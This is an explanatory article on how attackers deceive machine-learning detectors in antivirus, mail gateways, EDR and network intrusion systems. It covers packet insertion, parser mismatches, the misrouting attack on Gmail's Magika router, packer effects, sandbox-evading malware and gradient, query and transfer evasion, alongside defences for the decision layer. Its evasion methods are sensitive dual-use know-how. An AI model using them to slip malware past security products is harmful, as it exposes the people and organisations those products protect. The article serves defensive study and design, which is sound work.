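# How attackers deceive machine-learning detectors in security products, and how the decision layer can limit the damage

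## How a machine-learning detector reaches a verdict

Antivirus programs, mail gateways, endpoint agents and network intrusion detection systems all contain a detector, a component that judges whether a file, a running process or a stream of traffic is malicious. The oldest kind compares each item with a record of known malware. Many commercial products now also use machine-learning models trained on large collections of malicious and harmless examples. The model gives each new item a numerical score for how malicious it looks.

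The model is one part of a longer chain. First, the sensing stage turns raw activity into data the model can use by collecting files or packets, parsing and unpacking them, routing them to the right scanner, and measuring their properties. In the classification stage, the learned model turns those measurements into a score. The decision layer combines scores with other evidence, using rules, further models and sometimes people, to choose a verdict and a response. The product then carries out the response, such as delivering the message, deleting the file or disconnecting the laptop from the network. In the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the proceedings of an expert workshop, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory argued that attackers can target every stage of such a system. He added that nobody had a useful measure of how robust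 the whole chain is.

### Signatures, rules and learned models

A signature is a fixed pattern, such as the hash of a file (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes) or a run of bytes that occurs in one malware family. Checking for a signature is fast and takes little computation, and a match is strong evidence that the file is malicious. However, signatures only work on malware that somebody has already caught.

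A rule, which vendors also call a heuristic, is broader. An analyst writes a condition that tends to indicate a malicious file, such as a Word document starting a command interpreter, and the product applies it to files nobody has examined. A training program instead produces a learned model by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible. The model can respond to combinations of properties that no analyst would have thought to write down, but it is often hard to explain why a particular file received its score.

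Vendors added machine learning because malware changes faster than signatures can be updated. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) reported that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocked differed from day to day, so a list of yesterday's hashes would miss many of today's. According to Google, a new deep-learning scanner raised daily detection of Office documents containing malicious scripts by 10% and improved the detection rate during sudden bursts of attacks by 150%. These are relative figures from a vendor about its own product, reported without a false positive rate, so they are better evidence that detection improved than of how much it improved.

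Security products still use older detection methods alongside machine learning. Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus lists heuristics and expert-written rules, small models that return a verdict within milliseconds on the computer, and heavier models in the cloud. In *EMBER2024*, a public benchmark for malware classifiers, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe a similar mix across the roughly 70 antivirus products behind VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with all of them. Even together, these products can miss malware. Over 64 weeks, the researchers collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the products detected at first.

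### The path of one attachment

Suppose a Word document containing a macro, a small embedded program, arrives at a company's mail gateway. Google and Microsoft have each described enough of their mail filters to show how the filters would process it.

The gateway receives a connection and a message. In Microsoft's account of its Office 365 filter, the early checks cover the reputation of the sending address and domain, then whether the message authenticates as coming from an authorised mailer. The filter then examines the attachment, which at this point is a string of bytes with some metadata about its origin. An antivirus engine compares it with known malware and identifies its true file type, regardless of its extension.

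The next step is routing, which sends each file to a suitable scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) explains that running the most advanced classifiers on every Gmail attachment would be too slow and expensive. Gmail runs a quick signature scan first, and routers then pass the remaining files to scanners that specialise in their type. One of these routers, Magika, is a neural network. The version described in the paper takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and outputs a probability for each possible content type. Magika belongs to the sensing stage because its output determines which model will examine the file and contains no judgment about malice. If a PDF is sent to the scanner for Windows programs, it effectively goes unexamined.

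For the Word document, the right scanner begins with an analyser that parses the file, extracts the macro, undoes any obfuscation (deliberate scrambling of code) and computes a list of numbers called features. Each feature is a measured property of the file, and the model cannot use anything the list omits. Joyce and colleagues published one such list in full for Windows programs. Its 2,568 numbers cover, among other things, the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, 76 strings and string patterns, the header fields and the digital signature. Another 88 features record errors and warnings from the parser, since malicious files often fail to parse cleanly. For a PDF or an Android app, only the first 696 numbers carry any information.

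The model turns the list into a score, and the decision layer compares the score with a threshold, the value above which the product treats a file as malicious. Microsoft (2017) describes a case from 24 October 2017 in which a user in St Petersburg downloaded the new Bad Rabbit ransomware, disguised as a Flash update. Models using metadata rated the file as suspicious, but not enough to block it, so the cloud service had the computer lock the file and upload it. A neural network then correctly classified it as malware, with a probability of 81.6%. This was below the default blocking threshold of 90%, which Microsoft had chosen to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran.

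Meanwhile the service was running its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and recording what it did. This process, which vendors call detonation, adds dynamic features, observed while the program runs, to the static ones read from the file. With both, the score was 90.7%, and at 11:31, after nine people had become victims, the service blocked the file for the next customer who downloaded it. The classifier had classified the file correctly within seconds, but the decision layer had let it run. Microsoft presented the episode as a success for layered defence, but also pointed out that a customer willing to accept more false positives could have set a lower threshold and protected the first machine.

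A mail filter can usually draw on several kinds of evidence and choose among several responses. Gmail's deep-learning scanner runs in parallel with older scanners, and one decision engine uses all their results to reach a verdict. Microsoft's Safe Attachments opens attachments in a virtual environment and lets an administrator choose how the filter responds. It can deliver the attachment and track what happens, or quarantine the message. It can also deliver the text immediately, with a placeholder for the attachment until scanning finishes, typically within 15 minutes. The Office 365 filter can also remove a malicious message from mailboxes after delivery if the verdict comes late.

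The verdict also affects later ones. Once the filter has found a malicious attachment, its hash goes onto a reputation list that blocks the same file elsewhere, and users can report missed threats and false alarms. Retraining needs far more labels, and it has to continue indefinitely because malicious and benign software both change, which researchers call concept drift. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from antivirus scans at least 30 days after a file first appeared, by which time vendors have had a chance to update their signatures. They counted a file as malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest as uncertain. This is sensible, but the labels are other detectors' verdicts, so a malicious file that every product still misses after a month goes into the training data as benign.

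### File scanners, endpoint agents and network detectors

The steps described for the attachment are those of a file scanner. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on a computer, flags suspicious behaviour and can isolate the machine. A network intrusion detector analyses only network traffic. All three follow the same stages but use different data.

| | File scanner | EDR agent | Network intrusion detector |
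|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The bytes of a file | Process starts, command lines, changes to files and settings | Packets on a network link |
| Typical features | Header fields, strings, byte statistics, behaviour in a sandbox | Sequences of behaviour, and which process started which | Duration, volume, packet sizes and timing of each flow |
| What receives the score | A file | A process or a chain of processes | A flow, or one machine's traffic over a period |
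| Usual actions | Release, block, quarantine | Alert, stop the process, isolate the machine | Alert, or drop the connection |
| Can it wait for a verdict? | Often, if it can hold the file | Only partly, since the best evidence appears once the program runs | Rarely, without delaying traffic |

The last row is important for the decision layer. In Microsoft's endpoint product, suspicious sequences of behaviour trigger cloud models that analyse the whole process tree. This evidence is richer than a file's header and harder to fake without abandoning the attack, but it arrives only after the attack has begun.

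### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two proportions describe how often a detector errs:

- detection rate = malicious inputs flagged ÷ all malicious inputs
- false positive rate = benign inputs flagged ÷ all benign inputs

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false positive rate, so a detection rate means little unless the false positive rate is given with it. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier built from many small decision trees on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks, then tested it on 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%.

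Even a 1% false positive rate produces too many false alarms at high volumes. Gmail was scanning more than 300 billion attachments a week in 2020, and if nearly all of them were harmless, that rate would mean close to 3 billion false alarms every week. Because attacks are rare, false alarms would also far outnumber true ones. Many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, and at that rate the same model catches less malware. The benchmark is also probably easier than real use, because it leaves out doubtful files, which at least one antivirus product flagged but fewer than five unrelated products did.

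The same classifier did much worse on the 6,315 files that all the products had first missed. It scored 0.90 on malware families absent from the training data but only 0.57 on the initially missed files. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious and a perfect score is 1. The mix of files does not explain the gap, because a higher ratio of benign to malicious files tends to lower this score, and the test on new families had the higher ratio (about 112 to 1, against 48 to 1). Files that other detectors have already missed seem to be hard to classify for reasons beyond novelty.

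### The vocabulary of attacks

The errors described so far do not require an attacker to target the model. For attacks that do, the US standards institute NIST maintains a taxonomy and terminology, numbered AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

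In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious input so that a trained detector passes it, without changing the model. Poisoning corrupts the data or labels from which the detector learns. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, so much that its owner may have to switch it off, while targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to associate a trigger pattern with a wrong answer, and the attacker then adds the trigger to inputs they want the detector to pass. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies examples but doesn't control their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic for malware, because anyone can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures or other external methods determine the labels.

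Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it fully, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals but can often submit inputs and observe scores or verdicts. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features a product measures but not the model's parameters. An attacker without access to the target can also build a deceptive input against a substitute model and then try it on the real one, which is called a transfer attack.

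White-box attacks are sometimes possible outside the laboratory. Nasr and colleagues found that Gmail's production router had the same parameters as the version Google had released as open source, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on that component.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional cybersecurity. This exclusion matters for security products because an attacker can deceive an EDR system by stopping its agent from recording events, an attack the taxonomy does not cover.

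### How malware differs from images

Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition, where a researcher slightly alters the pixels of a photograph until a classifier mislabels it. Attack conditions differ in three ways for malware and network traffic, and some of these differences favour the attacker while others favour the defender.

An attacker who modifies a file or traffic to evade a detector must keep it working. Pixels in an image can be changed almost freely, but a program with one wrong byte may not start. Researchers therefore distinguish feature space, the numbers the model receives, from problem space, the real files or packets. A change that would evade the model in feature space may be impossible to make in a real file, because features depend on one another and on the format. At the National Academies workshop, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University reserved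 the term "realizable" for attacks that modify the actual file, keep its malicious effect and avoid detection. An evasion result that exists only in feature space is weak evidence that a product is at risk.

Nasr and colleagues point out that whether a file is malware depends on what it does, not on how it looks to a person, so changing a thousand bytes works as well as changing ten. For example, bytes inside an HTML comment have no effect on the page a reader sees. An altered photograph, by contrast, has to look the same to a person, so image researchers measure an attack by how small the change is. A defence that holds only against small changes therefore protects less in malware detection than it would for photographs.

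The attacker can also try repeatedly. At the same workshop, Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech described how an adversary can send test packets and note which ones get through. If each new variant of a file had an independent 94.48% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of 20 variants would pass would be 1 − 0.9448²⁰, or about 68%. Real variants are not independent, and a good detector may catch all 20 for the same reason. But a real attacker can also use each result to choose the next attempt.

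Designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate is an open problem, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The decision layer will therefore receive some wrong scores however well a vendor trains its model. It will also receive scores like Bad Rabbit's 81.6%, which correctly indicated malware but was too low to trigger a block. The question for anyone building or buying such a product is which errors a better model can prevent and which the decision layer must contain.

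## Deceiving the sensing stage

A classifier can score only the data it receives. If the sensing stage produces the wrong data from a malicious file, the model can score those data correctly and the product will still let the malware through. Attackers cause this error by exploiting a semantic gap, which is a difference between how the detector and the target computer or application interpret the same bytes. Retraining the model does not close the gap, because the error occurs before the data reach the model.

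### Packets that only one side accepts

A network intrusion detector usually copies each packet that passes on a link and infers what the receiving machine will do with it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that the packets alone don't contain enough information for this. The receiving machine may never get a packet, may reject it, or may join it to other packets in an unexpected way.

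In what Ptacek and Newsham called an insertion attack, the detector accepts packets that the target rejects. The attacker scatters such packets through a malicious request. The detector reconstructs a request full of meaningless characters and finds no attack in it, while the target discards the extra packets and receives the original request. In the opposite case, the target accepts packets that the detector rejects, so the detector's copy of the request is missing parts. They called this "evasion", a narrower meaning than the word has in machine learning. Making the detector stricter about which packets it accepts makes insertion harder but evasion easier, so the detector is safe from both only if it accepts exactly the packets that the target accepts.

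Some mismatches are ordinary bugs. Packets carry checksums, numbers that let a recipient detect damage, and most operating systems discard a packet whose checksum is wrong. A detector that doesn't verify checksums will process packets that the target ignores, and adding the check fixes the bug.

Resolving other mismatches requires information that the detector doesn't have. A packet expires after passing a limited number of routers, so it may reach the detector but not the target. To know this, the detector needs a map of the network. Overlapping data are even harder to handle. Networks split data into pieces labelled with their positions, and the recipient puts them back together. If two pieces contain different bytes for the same position, the recipient has to choose which to keep. In 1998 Windows NT 4.0 always kept the bytes that arrived first, while Linux let later bytes replace earlier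 ones in some types of overlap. The same packets could therefore produce a harmless request on one machine and an attack on another.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular network monitoring systems by sending a well-known attack on a web server past them, varying how they split, ordered and damaged the packets. A real computer at the receiving end showed whether each version would have arrived intact. All four systems recognised the attack in its plain form, but none recognised it once the researchers had split its packets into fragments, which is a normal feature of the internet protocol. One system could reassemble fragments but did not search the resulting stream for attacks. The researchers warned against ranking the products by the number of failed tests, since one bug could cause many failures.

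These systems searched for fixed patterns, but a learned model that reads the reconstructed traffic has the same weakness. A model that uses only flow statistics, such as duration and volume, depends less on exact reassembly, although inserted packets still change those statistics.

*Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) compared how recent operating systems and three widely used detectors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, reassemble overlapping data. The detectors only partly matched the operating systems, so both kinds of attack are still possible. Some of the flaws received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Windows and Linux had also changed how they handle some overlaps since earlier studies, so a detector that matches its targets when installed can stop matching them after an update.

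### Files that the scanner and the application parse differently

Attackers can deceive a file scanner when it identifies a file's type and when it parses the file. Jana and Shmatikov (2012) attacked both steps in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*. Their "chameleon" attacks make the scanner infer the wrong file type. In their "werewolf" attacks, the scanner infers the right type but parses the file's structure differently from the application that opens it.

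Both kinds of attack change only the file's metadata, the fields that describe its contents, and leave the malicious code intact. To make the test as easy as possible for the scanners, Jana and Shmatikov used five simple viruses that were already in the standard databases. They counted an attack as successful only if the scanner detected the original file but missed the altered one, and at least one target application could still process the altered file. They found 45 such exploits and tested them on 36 antivirus scanners through VirusTotal. Every scanner was vulnerable to some of them. One exploit worked against 35 of the scanners, while two others each worked against only one.

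In one case, an unexpected value in a Word document caused a scanner to treat the document as macro-free, although Microsoft Office opened it and ran the infected macro. In another, several scanners tried to decompress a whole help file before scanning it, failed partway through because of an altered field, and reported the file clean. The Windows help viewer could still decompress the part before that field.

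The obvious answer is to write a better parser, and Jana and Shmatikov spent much of their paper explaining why this is so hard. Suppose *S* is the set of files that obey a format's specification. Each application *i* also accepts some set *D*ᵢ of files that break the rules, because users expect damaged files to open. A scanner that protects people with *n* different applications has to handle every file in

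*S* ∪ *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ

and, for each file outside *S*, examine every result that any of those applications would produce. It has to copy the applications' bugs as well. Being more tolerant than the application doesn't help either. Many scanners ignored checksums inside archives, on the reasonable theory that this could only make them accept more files, and the resulting differences still let malware through.

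A scanner also can't reject every malformed file. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows executables in circulation have structural anomalies. Even closely related programs can differ in which malformed files they open. One of Jana and Shmatikov's altered archives opened in a standard Linux archiving tool but failed in a graphical front end for the same tool.

The tests are limited because they used the command-line versions of scanners, which cannot watch what happens when a user opens a file, and because the products are now more than a decade old. Scanning on the user's computer helps with archives, since the scanner can check the files after the user extracts them. However, the host-based scanner in the experiment still missed the altered Word document because it, too, relied on its own parser.

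### Misrouting malware in Gmail

Three of the exploits from 2012 also got past Gmail's scanner, whose design Jana and Shmatikov did not know. More than a decade later, Nasr and colleagues, with Google's permission, attacked Magika, the neural network Gmail uses to route files by type.

Magika works in the second of Gmail's three scanning phases, between the signature scan and the specialised scanners. Google added it to the older, rule-based routers because it identified ordinary files better. It raised a combined measure of precision and detection rate for file types by 12% and sent 11% more files to the specialised scanners for malicious documents. Its developers had not designed it to withstand attack, and said so when they released it.

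Misrouting lets the attacker avoid the hardest task, hiding malicious content from the scanner built to find it. The attacker then has to get past only the signature scan and the routers.

Because the production model had the same parameters as the open-source release, Nasr and colleagues could calculate how strongly each byte influenced Magika's output. Their algorithm tried changes to the most influential bytes, kept the change that increased the model's error most, and repeated. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When they ignored whether a file would still open, changing five bytes deceived Magika in 90% of cases.

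They then limited the attack to bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as comments and descriptive text, in seven common formats. The 90% success rate now required changing 13 bytes. With more changes, the attack succeeded on all the files, and Office documents needed the most. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so changing 13 bytes altered just under 1% of the model's input, even though 13 bytes is a far smaller share of a file several megabytes long.

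The 90% figure measures success against the router. For Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues report a single proof of concept. They picked a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so the signature scan wouldn't stop it, and altered it to deceive both Magika and the older file-type checks. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send any malicious PDF with a .pdf extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account the researchers controlled.

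The file opened correctly on an Ubuntu Linux computer. On other systems, the missing extension might have stopped it from opening or discouraged the recipient from trying. A complete bypass was therefore possible, but one delivered file is not enough to estimate how often the attack would work. The researchers checked that the malware still functioned in the files used for this proof of concept, but they did not check every format in the larger experiment.

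#### The defence and its secret

Google could stop using the public parameters in production, but attackers could still train substitute models and try a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the design and training method, had similar data, and lacked only the production model's parameters and secrets.

Several defences gave less protection than they first appeared to. Retraining the model from a different random start cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack built on one substitute from 90% to 35%, but attackers regained most of that loss by training several substitutes and looking for changes that deceived all of them. Moving the slices of the file that the model reads, and keeping their positions secret, helped more, but an attacker who trained enough substitutes with varied positions still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Training the model on attacked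 files lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed up to fifteen. Attackers could still beat this model by changing more bytes than the training had covered.

The defence that Google deployed uses AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds, using a secret key. A single AES round scrambles each of the 96 blocks in the 1,536 bytes before they reach the production model, which learns to classify the scrambled version. Identical blocks always produce the same scrambled block, so the model can still learn useful patterns. Full encryption would hide too much, and accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds. An attacker without the key can change the file but cannot work out how that change will affect the model's input.

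In the hardest transfer test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes with different keys and searched for changes that deceived all of them at once. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file.

This protection depends on keeping the key and the model's parameters secret. Anyone who obtains both can mount a white-box attack again, and Google would then have to train a new model with a new key. An attacker can also skip the substitute models and send many files to the real system to find one it misclassifies, which the researchers found more successful than transfer. Changing many bytes still causes errors, even when the changes are random. Most common binary formats have more than 1,000 changeable bytes near the start of the file, so an attacker can change far more than 50.

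The 20% figure is therefore good evidence that attackers can no longer easily use the published open-source model to attack the production one. A determined attacker might still exceed 20%, and like the 90% figure, it applies to the router. Nasr and colleagues say the attacks they described no longer work against the deployed system, but they give no success rate for the whole pipeline before or after the change.

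### What a model can learn from packed programs

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a routine that restores it when somebody runs it. A scanner that doesn't undo the packing measures the wrapper and the scrambled contents, not the original code that the computer will run. Software companies also pack their products to protect them from copying, so packing isn't proof of bad intent. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found packing in 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of benign ones in data from a commercial security vendor.

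"When Malware is Packin' Heat" tests whether a model that reads only static features can tell packed malware from packed legitimate software. Its dataset contains 392,168 Windows programs, most of which were packed for the study so that the packer used on each was known. The main experiments used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees.

In two experiments, badly chosen training sets made a malware classifier unreliable. In the first, all the benign training programs were unpacked and all the malicious ones packed. The classifier then wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked benign programs but 23.40% of packed benign ones. In the second, the benign training files were packed with one group of packers and the malicious files with another. When the researchers swapped the groups for the test, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, because the classifier had learned to recognise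 packers rather than malware.

Training a detector on benign and malicious files from the same packers worked much better than many experts expected. For single packers, it wrongly flagged about 4% to 10% of benign files and missed about 3% to 9% of malicious ones. Packers leave traces of the original program, such as the size of its data or some of the system functions it uses. These traces are statistically useful, but they do not necessarily describe what the program does.

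This is why the classifier did poorly on unfamiliar packers. The researchers left one packer at a time out of training and tested the classifier on it. For three of the packers, the false positive rates were 43.65%, 47.49% and 83.06%. A classifier trained on all the laboratory packers missed 41.98% of packed malware from the vendor's collection. When the researchers wrote a packer that encrypted the entire program, the classifier could not distinguish benign files from malicious ones. Malware authors often write their own packers, so the failures on new packers matter more for security than the good results on known ones.

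Commercial products apparently also treated packing as a sign of malware, as the badly trained classifier did. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal. At least five of the six engines that relied on machine learning and static features flagged 553 of them. Such an engine will catch a lot of packed malware in a test, but in many cases it is only detecting the packing. The decision layer should therefore not count "packed" and "malicious according to the static model" as two independent pieces of evidence.

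### Programs that behave well under analysis

Running a program in a sandbox avoids much of the packing problem, because the program has to restore its own code before it can do anything. But malware can check for signs of a virtual machine or monitoring software and behave harmlessly if it finds them. The sandbox then accurately records behavior that differs from what the program would do on the victim's computer. Jana and Shmatikov call such programs "split-personality" malware, though they did not measure how often they defeat real products.

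Malware can also evade a sandbox by waiting. Singh (2013), in *Hot Knives Through Butter*, put a sandbox's normal response time at a couple of minutes, compared with 30 to 45 minutes for a human analyst. Vendors need that speed to cope with the volume of files, and users won't wait long for an attachment. But if a program stays inactive during those minutes, the sandbox has no behavior to record. Running files for longer helps only until malware authors lengthen the delay.

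Making virtual environments more like real computers would also help. According to Jana and Shmatikov, a perfect imitation would need exact copies of the operating system and applications on every protected machine, realistic human responses to messages such as an offer to repair a damaged file, and no signs that reveal the analysis. A mail provider with millions of different customers cannot meet these requirements.

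The product should therefore weigh a sandbox result by what the program did. Encrypting test documents is strong evidence of ransomware, but opening, waiting and exiting is only weak evidence that the program is benign. In that case, the product should record how long the program ran and whether it completed its normal work.

### Bringing the detector closer to the target

The most direct remedy for parser disagreement is to use the target's own parser. Two of Jana and Shmatikov's attacks on compressed files failed against the open-source scanner ClamAV because it shared decompression code with the application. They also proposed that applications parse a file first and pass the result to the scanner. Since a malicious file can take over a vulnerable parser before the scan starts, the parser would have to run with very few privileges. This approach suits a scanner on the user's own computer.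 A mail gateway often can't tell which application will open an attachment, and a network monitor has to maintain a current record of which operating system each machine runs.

Normalisation changes the input so that only one interpretation remains. For example, a mail gateway can rewrite a file's extension to match the type it inferred, which makes the recipient's computer more likely to open the file as that type, although users can still choose a different application. More thorough normalisation requires the gateway to parse the file correctly first, so the gateway can repeat the same parsing mistakes. A passive network monitor can't normalise anything because it receives only copies of the packets.

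A gateway can also send an ambiguous file to the scanner for every type it might be. If Magika labels a file as an image while an older check labels it as a PDF, scanning it as both ensures that it reaches the scanner the attacker tried to avoid. This takes more computing time, and attackers could overload the service with files that match many types, so Jana and Shmatikov suggested rejecting files with an abnormally high number of possible types. The approach also fails when every type check makes the same mistake. In the Gmail proof of concept, the researchers deceived the older checks along with Magika, so a gateway that used extra scanners only when the checks disagreed might not have caught the file.

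### Missing data as evidence

A scanner needs a third result besides "malicious" and "clean", for files that it could not examine properly. Some scanners failed to decompress a help file and then reported it as clean. If part of a file remains unexamined, the sensing stage should report that to the decision layer, which can hold the file or send it for further analysis.

Many ordinary executables have structural anomalies, so treating every irregularity as an attack would be excessive. A detector can give small irregularities to the model as features, as the *EMBER2024* benchmark does with parser errors and warnings, and reserve stronger responses for failures that hide content. In network traffic, an irregularity is sometimes a clearer sign of an attack. Overlapping pieces of data are rare, and Ptacek and Newsham considered a connection made up entirely of them almost certainly an attack.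 They admitted that an alert is much less useful when it doesn't identify the kind of attack, but it is still better than no alert.

The same reasoning applies to telemetry, the stream of events that a sensor reports. An attacker who gains enough control over a computer can stop its endpoint agent from recording or sending events. An attacker can also make a network monitor lose data without breaking into anything, by flooding it with traffic until it drops packets. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a passive monitor is "fail-open", meaning that the network keeps running without protection when the monitor crashes. The monitor is also easier to overload than the machines it protects, because it has to follow the traffic of all of them.

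To the decision layer, a sensor that has stopped working can look the same as one with nothing to report. A product can tell them apart if its sensors regularly report that they are working and how much data they have dropped, and if it treats a missing report as an event. Agents also go silent because of updates, crashes and closed laptops, so the next step is to compare sources. A laptop that sends neither agent events nor network traffic is probably switched off. If its agent is silent but the network monitor still records its traffic, somebody should investigate. Ptacek and Newsham advised administrators to assume, after a successful break-in, that further attacks were going undetected.

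## Deceiving classifiers of files

Even when a product's sensing stage works perfectly, an attacker can make its model give malware a low score. A classifier learns which properties were common in malicious training files and which were common in benign ones. Many of those properties have little to do with what a program does, so an attacker can change them without changing the malicious code.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

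Researchers describe evasion as a search for the change that lowers a file's malicious score the most while the file keeps working. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, stated the problem in a form that covers programs, PDFs, images and sound. In simplified notation, let *z* be a malicious file, *T* a series of changes to it, φ the feature extraction that turns a file into numbers, and *f* the model's score. The attacker tries to

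minimise *f*(φ(*T*(*z*)))

and succeeds if the score drops below the product's threshold. The changes have to satisfy four constraints:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain kinds of change automatically. Someone without a program's source code can often add content to it but not safely remove any.
- Preserved semantics: the altered file must still do what the original did. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers choose a set of tests that both versions must pass.
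- Plausibility: the file must look like a normal example of its kind to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that the product does before it runs the model, such as removing code that can never execute.

An attack that ignores one of these constraints can look stronger than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier attack that added entries, such as permissions, to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs. The app still worked, but a product could undo the attack by discarding permissions the app never used.

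Real changes also have side effects. To make a program appear to use a certain system function, an attacker has to insert the call, give it valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. Each addition can alter features that the attacker didn't intend to touch. If *x* is the original list of features and δ is the change the attacker wants, the altered file has the features

φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

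where η stands for the side effects. They can push the score in either direction, and for software the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results about how changes to a file relate to changes in its features. The first is that a real evasive file can exist only if some permitted change to the features would evade the model. This is useful to a defender because if no permitted change evades the model, no real file will either, provided the defender has described the permitted changes correctly. The second is that a permitted change that evades the model guarantees a real evasive file only if the attacker also knows transformations that can produce every permitted change in the features. Unlike someone altering an image, a malware author usually can't assume this.

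### A toy classifier

A small linear model shows how an attack can succeed without touching the malicious code. Suppose a detector computes

score = −1.0 + 2.0 × *packed* + 1.5 × *call* − 0.4 × *strings*

and flags any file that scores above 0. *Packed* is 1 if the file has a packed section, *call* is 1 if it uses a suspicious system function, and *strings* counts pieces of text that are common in benign software. The number −1.0, called the bias, is the score of a file with none of these properties.

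A malicious program with a packed section, the suspicious call and no benign strings scores −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.5. The attacker can't remove the call because the malware can't work without it. Unpacking the file would lower the score only to 0.5 and would expose the original code to signature scans. Adding benign strings is easier. Six of them lower the score to 0.1, which the detector still flags, but a seventh lowers it to −0.3, and the detector no longer flags the file. The program never reads the strings, so it behaves the same.

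Side effects make the attack slightly harder. If the strings need their own section, and the model adds 0.5 to the score for an extra section, seven strings leave the score at 0.2, so the attacker needs eight.

The vendor could also reduce the weight of each string from −0.4 to −0.2. Without the extra section, the attacker would then need 13 strings instead of seven, but strings are very easy to add. The underlying weakness is that benign content lowers the model's score. This was reasonable in the training data, where few people had added such content to deceive a detector. Real products can share the weakness, as a 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus showed. A vendor can avoid it by using a monotone model, in which added content can never lower the score.

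### How attackers search for a change

Anyone who can read the toy model's four numbers can work out the attack by hand. Real models have thousands of features and combine them in complicated ways, so attackers use software to search for a change that deceives the model. The search methods differ mainly in how much the attacker has to know about the model.

A gradient measures how quickly the score changes as each input changes. An attacker with white-box access, meaning the whole model, can calculate the gradient and alter the inputs that matter most, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail's file router. The model's score must vary smoothly, as a neural network's does. The method doesn't work directly on decision trees, whose scores move in jumps and have no useful gradient. Bytes take only whole values from 0 to 255, so the attacker also has to replace each calculated change with an actual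 byte that comes close to it. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, inserted at most 4 KB into malicious programs and used gradients to choose the contents. Several neural networks that read raw bytes became worse at detecting the programs within 5 to 20 rounds of changes.

In a query-based attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and uses the result for each altered file to choose the next alteration. A numerical score helps because it shows whether a change made the file look less malicious to the model. If the toy detector returned only a verdict, it would return the same one for a file with no benign strings and a file with six. The attacker also needs to submit many files without the vendor noticing. A vendor can check a cloud service for a series of closely related files from one source, but can't monitor queries to a detector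 that runs offline on the attacker's machine.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target during the search, but it needs a substitute model that makes similar mistakes. In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) investigated when such attacks work. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to measure how much an attacker could gain by changing each feature. They calculated this by multiplying the range of a feature's contributions by the number of files in which its contribution was above average. Attacks transferred between detectors that shared features with high values on this measure. Two vendors that train on the same public features may therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks, even if their models have different designs.

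### Feature vectors and working files

Many published attacks did not produce a file. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) noted that these attacks output a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what an evasive file would look like. Nobody can run a feature vector, and turning it back into a program is difficult because several files can match the same numbers, or none may. Park and Yener concluded that such a vector poses no immediate threat.

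A well-known early attack in this group evaded a neural network that detects Android malware in 50% to 84% of cases, depending on the network's design, by changing entries in a vector of 545,333 features. Another, MalGAN, had a reported success rate of 100% against Windows malware detectors. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, pointed out that neither attack had produced a malicious file. MalGAN also required the attacker to know every feature the target used, and its tests used only the list of functions a program imports, which is too little information for a modern detector.

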